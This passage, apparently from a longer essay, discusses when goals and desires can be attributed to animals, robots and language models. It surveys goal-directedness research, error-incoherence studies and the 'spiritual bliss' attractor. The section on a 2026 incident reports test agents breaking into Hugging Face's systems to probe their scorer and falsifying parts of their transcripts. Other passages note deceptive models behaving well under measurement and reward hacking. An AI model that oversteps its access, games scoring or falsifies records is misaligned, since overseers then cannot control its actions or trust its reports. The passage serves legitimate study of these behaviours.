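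Adults are often undecided about whether to describe a robot's behavior in mechanical or mental terms. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people pictures of a childlike robot called iCub in 34 everyday scenes. For each scene, people moved a slider between a mechanical description and a mental one. In a card game, the two descriptions were that iCub had briefly lost its balance and that it had tried to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards. On a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), the average was about 41.

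In a later study, Marchesi and colleagues (2022) had people watch films alongside iCub. People shifted towards mental descriptions when the robot reacted to the films as a person might, but not when it made repetitive, machinelike movements. Both studies show that a robot's reactions can change how people describe it, whatever its goals are. They don't show what people literally believe about iCub, because someone can choose "tried to cheat" as the clearer description of a picture without thinking that a robot has intentions.

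### Three ways biologists speak of goals

In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha separates three uses of "goal". Some biologists use it for the end point that a process reliably reaches, such as the frog that a tadpole develops into. Researchers who study animal minds usually mean something the animal represents in its mind. Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say that a worker bee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be raised instead, although they don't mean that she has this thought.

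A rat that presses from habit has a goal in the first sense because it reliably gets food. It also has a goal in the evolutionary sense, survival, which its eating serves. The devaluation test helps determine whether the rat represents the food as a goal when it presses. The studies with triangles, circles and iCub instead support claims about observers. Okasha raises the possibility that all the processes biologists call goal-directed share only the reaction they produce in us. The studies make this plausible but can't establish it, because the same reaction is often correct when people watch each other.

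Experiments on freshwater plankton can separate two uses of the word "goal". Plankton move up and down each day, and tests with artificial lights indicate that this keeps the brightness around them roughly constant. The behavior probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. An experimenter who moved the lights would conclude that the plankton's goal was a certain level of light, while an evolutionary biologist might say that their goal was to hide. Neither description implies that plankton have a mental picture of light or predators.

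Flexible behaviour can also mislead an observer about an animal's mind. Portia spiders scan their surroundings and then make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Okasha reports experiments suggesting that they follow a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they look as if they are planning a route. Changing the lines would reveal this rule, but watching more successful hunts probably wouldn't.

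Dickinson proposed two tests for a goal in the mental sense. The animal's action must depend on whether it currently wants the outcome, and on whether the action brings that outcome about. Nelson describes an experiment related to the second test, in which rats learned to press two levers for pellets, and then pressing one of them also began to delay a sugary drink. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, but rats that had earned 360 did not. Okasha thinks Dickinson's second test is too demanding, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn about causes in this way.

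Even passing both tests may not satisfy a critic who doubts that an animal's states are about anything. The toy equation for a goal-directed rat responds to a change in v, and a thermostat responds when its owner turns down the dial, but most people wouldn't credit either with intentionality. The real rats, however, learned in one situation that a particular food was bad and used that knowledge in another, while the controls kept pressing the lever after a different food had made them ill. Some state in the rats must have linked the lever with that specific food, which is at least a reason to say that the state was about the food.

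Simple programs can also link an action with a specific outcome. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated agent that learns to press a lever and then collect food, whose value later changes from 1 to −1. The model is meant to reproduce results with rats, in which devaluation affects behaviour after moderate training but not after extensive training. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, a simulated agent learns to leave through the left exit, and then its goal changes to the right exit. It adapts more readily after 40,000 training steps than after 320,000.

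Okasha points out that if real and as-if intentionality can produce exactly the same behaviour, no behavioural experiment can tell them apart.

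## Evidence from language models and AI agents

Researchers can restart a language model from exactly the same state by running the same weights on the same text again, whereas they can't return a rat to exactly the state it was in before it pressed a lever. Because each token is sampled randomly, the runs diverge, and researchers can see whether they go wrong in the same way each time.

Hägele and colleagues used repeated runs to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

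error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose three thermostats are set to keep a room at 20 degrees. The first always heats it to 25, so its squared error is 25, all from bias. The second heats it to 15 on half of all days and to 25 on the others. Its average is correct, so its mean squared error, also 25, comes entirely from variance. The third heats the room to 20 or 30 equally often, so its squared bias and its variance are both 25. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error, so the three thermostats have an error-incoherence of 0, 1 and 0.5.

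The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety (such as how the model would respond to being disconnected), and repairs to real software, which they scored by the tests the repaired code passed.

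Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer runs were substantially more incoherent. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length itself is probably not the cause, and that a run may become long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

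Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, but bias can build up too. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 and also shifts the result by 0.1 in a fixed direction. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n². Variance makes up 99 per cent of the error after one step, 50 per cent after 100 steps and 20 per cent after 400. A steady pull towards a wrong goal would therefore make errors less incoherent in longer runs. In the experiments, errors became more incoherent in longer runs, which is some evidence against such a pull. However, little in these tasks would have led the models to aim at anything other than the right answer.

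Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32 reduced variance without changing bias. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, which can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email, with the alternatives.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey measures people's judgments, and a company with many projects may look incoherent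 only because an observer can't follow them all.

### A transformer that imitates an optimiser

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues knew exactly what the goal was. They used a simple optimiser that moved in steps of fixed length down a bowl-shaped function, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. They trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to write out the optimiser's next step as a string of digits. During testing, each transformer had to continue from its own earlier predictions, so its mistakes could accumulate.

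Larger transformers ended up closer to the bottom of the bowl. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

A larger transformer can have lower bias and lower variance and still be more incoherent by this measure, which is the share of total error due to variance. If its squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.03 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.03, its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.06 while its incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The experiment also adds to the argument that exact optimisers are vanishingly rare among dynamical systems. None of the transformers became an exact optimiser, but training brought them close enough to move towards the minimum.

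### Incoherent errors and incoherent goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity to do the wrong thing. The smaller transformers had a large bias, but nobody would say they wanted to reach a different part of the bowl. Similarly, the thermostat with the faulty sensor has the correct internal setting, but its error is all bias.

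Variance doesn't show that a system lacks a goal, either. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever misses its target, but it is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the same measure. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and would look incoherent if we compared each of her moves with a single correct one.

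The critic also worries that a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone is measuring it. A defender of the measure can reply that such a model would consistently produce one unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. But the bias would appear only if the tests included a situation in which the model acts on its hidden goal. Otherwise, the researchers would be analysing its few unintended errors.

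The critic quotes a reply in which Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all dynamical systems as optimisers are. AI companies don't choose systems at random, and they are trying hard to build ones that can carry out long tasks. This answers the argument that future systems won't be optimisers because optimisers are rare, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that making them optimisers takes considerable effort.

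In a comment under the critique, one of the researchers accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The abstract that Hägele and colleagues published with the ICLR conference uses "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, they say the relationship between intelligence and incoherent errors is inconsistent, and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding. They still present the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

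That prediction goes well beyond the experiments, which used models that are now several generations old. It also depends on treating variance as one kind of failure. Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three, each with its own cause and remedy.

### Where conversations end up

An observer can let a model run without a task to see what it tends towards, and not just how well it hits a target. Anthropic did this for the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom.

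In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had emerged without intentional training.

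Models also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions in automated safety tests, where they had specific and sometimes harmful tasks to perform. The basin of attraction, if that is the right term, therefore extends well beyond idle conversation, though most of these runs had not reached the state when the test stopped.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven models. Each model held five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

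Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than the characteristics of a particular model. Their results show that it isn't limited to one company's models. But a model's characteristics clearly matter, since three of the seven models mostly didn't reach it, including a Claude model. The classification also depended on a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six ordered stages, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Having such a list may make a judge more likely to find the expected progression.

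Conversations on other subjects have characteristic end states too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared where the debates ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started in a region shared by all the models and moved towards one typical of that model. This still happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

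One of their statistics is less convincing. To show that the end regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But if W(A) and W(B) are the two spreads and m is the distance between the centres of the two regions, the average squared distance is

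W(A) + W(B) + m²

Dividing this by W(A) gives more than 1 even when the centres coincide, unless the other model has no spread. Two completely overlapping regions of equal spread score 2. The eight reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and half are below 2. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence for typical end regions than this score is.

When different models debated each other, they tended to move towards each other's usual end regions, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku changed relatively little, and other models moved towards its usual patterns, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by the other models. As with Beer's circle-catching agent, the end state depends partly on the surroundings, which here include another model.

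### Preference or by-product

Two copies of Claude in conversation reliably arrive at spiritual bliss, but this doesn't show that Claude wanted to get there. Ko and Geiping mention the simpler explanation that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other's. If every message were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the sixtieth reply would be almost 19 times as warm as the opening remark, without either copy needing to aim for that. Wang and colleagues similarly found that repeated paraphrasing led to cycles, though no one had asked for repetition.

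A preference can be a by-product of training, just as a person's taste for some foods is a by-product of childhood. The useful test is whether the model's behaviour depends on the state it supposedly prefers. If it does, the model should take opportunities to reach that state, give up something else for it, and find different ways to steer the conversation back when its partner changes the subject.

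One result in the Anthropic system card counts against a preference for bliss. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. Perhaps the emoji and silences are what remains when two polite speakers have said goodbye but cannot end the conversation. Researchers could test this by giving the copies another task to move on to after saying goodbye.

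Claude's own account doesn't settle the question. When researchers showed it the transcripts, it described such exchanges as joyous, assuming it has experiences at all. But it might well say the same about many friendly conversations that it doesn't tend to bring about. A better test, adapted from the experiments with spoiled food, would be to separately persuade the model that spiritual talk harms its partner, then see whether it steers away from the subject before any harm occurs.

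Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4's preferences more directly by offering it pairs of tasks and telling it to complete whichever it preferred. Researchers turned its choices into ratings like chess ratings, in which a task gains points each time the model chooses it over another. Some of the options were to do nothing or to stop. These options rated above 87.2 per cent of the harmful tasks, but above only 7.9 per cent of the tasks with a positive impact.

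In another test, a second model simulated 850 users, and Claude could end any conversation. Claude ended conversations most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content, and least often when they wanted help with things like coding or legal questions. Training had presumably taught Claude to refuse harmful requests, so both tests may have measured refusal in another form. Still, the pattern carried over from refusing requests to choosing tasks and ending conversations, which is better evidence of a preference than a tendency seen in only one setting.

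### Effort towards an assigned goal

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. They first tested the model's abilities on smaller tasks, then compared its performance on a larger task with what those abilities should have made possible.

Suppose random choices would score 20 on the larger task, the model's abilities should allow it to score 80, and it scores 65. It has achieved 45 of the 60 points available above chance, or 75 per cent. A weaker model that could score at most 50, and scores 50, would be fully goal-directed by this standard despite performing worse.

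The tasks required models to gather information, think carefully and carry out plans. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging or discouraging prompts had only a moderate effect. This consistency suggests that the test measures a property of the model and not just the difficulty of a particular task.

However, it measures how diligently a model pursues an assigned goal and reveals little about which goals the model has of its own. A low score could mean that the model stopped trying, that it was pursuing something else, or that it has each ability separately but can't combine them. As with MacDermott's measure, the researcher has to choose the goal in advance.

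### One break-in, two motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to their test, or to find out how the automated scorer worked. Someone who knew only that they had attacked Hugging Face couldn't have told which goal they had.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the second motive, a wish to understand the scorer, seems to have been the main one behind the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

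This is much better evidence of a motive than the break-in alone, but it has weaknesses. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

Even a genuine record of an agent's reasoning may omit something that influenced its actions. But the reasoning can also influence those actions, because a language model's next output depends on the text so far, including what it has just written. If an intention is a state of the agent's own dynamics, then a written plan is plausibly at least part of one. Researchers could test this by changing the plan and running the agent again to see whether its actions change. They could also test whether an agent wanted only the answers by giving it the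 answers, in which case it should lose interest in the scorer.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which looks very different from a hot mess. But they influenced one another, so they can't count as 700 independent runs, and one incident doesn't show how most errors are distributed. Hägele and colleagues expect incoherent failures but think that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its designers didn't want, deserves relatively more attention. The attack also fits this warning, because an agent can pursue a score quite coherently.

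### What a next-word predictor could want

Dennett's test seems to favour attributing at least some desires to these agents, because knowing that they wanted to understand a scorer helps explain many otherwise separate actions. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend attributing desires to chatbots on interpretationist grounds. Interpretationist theories, including Dennett's, hold that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well they make sense of what it does.

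Another paper by Goldstein, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives an argument on the other side. A language model chooses words according to their probability. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will say no when asked whether A is true, no when asked whether B is true, and yes when asked whether A or B is true. These answers are inconsistent, even though each is reasonable alone.

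The problem extends to choices. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from best to worst. A is above B in two of the three, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two. If the model always chooses the option more likely to rank higher, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader can then charge it a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with A again after losing three pence.

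An agent that assigned a value to each option and chose the highest could not cycle like this. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, each option in the example averages 2, so the agent would have no reason to pay for any of the swaps. Goldstein thinks the cycling arises because choosing the likeliest description of an action is a different task from choosing the action with the highest expected value. He thinks language models may therefore lack the minimum coherence that beliefs and desires require.

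The cycle depends on how the model's probabilities are spread across the possible rankings. If one ranking has a probability above one half and the model always picks the option more likely to rank higher, its choices will follow that ranking. People's preferences sometimes form cycles too, and Dennett's method allows a predictor to assume perfect rationality at first and then adjust for departures from it. A result about ideal rationality therefore can't settle whether a model has desires. Anthropic's preference ratings don't show whether its model's choices formed cycles, because they place every task on a single scale, which can't represent a cycle.

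Goldstein also assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities for words reflect how likely the statements made with those words are to be true. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability for a different reason, which is that similar answers earned a reward. Suppose a trained model chooses between two options with odds that depend only on the difference between their values. If it favours A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, it will favour A over C by 4 to 1. Its preferences are then consistent even though each output is a random draw. Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid his result by violating his assumption, though he thinks this may make its probabilities considerably less accurate.

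In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons. This would help distinguish an agent trained on the results of its actions from a program trained only to predict the next word of a fixed text, whose predictions don't affect what it reads next. Many current systems have had both kinds of training. Butlin's conditions are easier to meet than those of theorists who require self-maintenance, since a system can learn from reward without keeping itself alive.

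It remains unclear whether the desires would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Goldstein notes that his results apply mainly to separate runs of a model, and that a single conversation could be more consistent. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, meaning the text of one conversation. The distinction matters because Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that context can change a model's beliefs. Much as Dennett would, they count a model as believing something if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. A one-sentence instruction to be a tax accountant changed the worldview that models expressed in a questionnaire, and a long conversation with a copy of themselves changed it further. Afterwards the models were less inclined to explain the world mechanistically and more inclined to call nature conscious. If beliefs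 and desires belong to the context, as Goldstein thinks they might, the agent that has them disappears whenever a new conversation replaces the old one.
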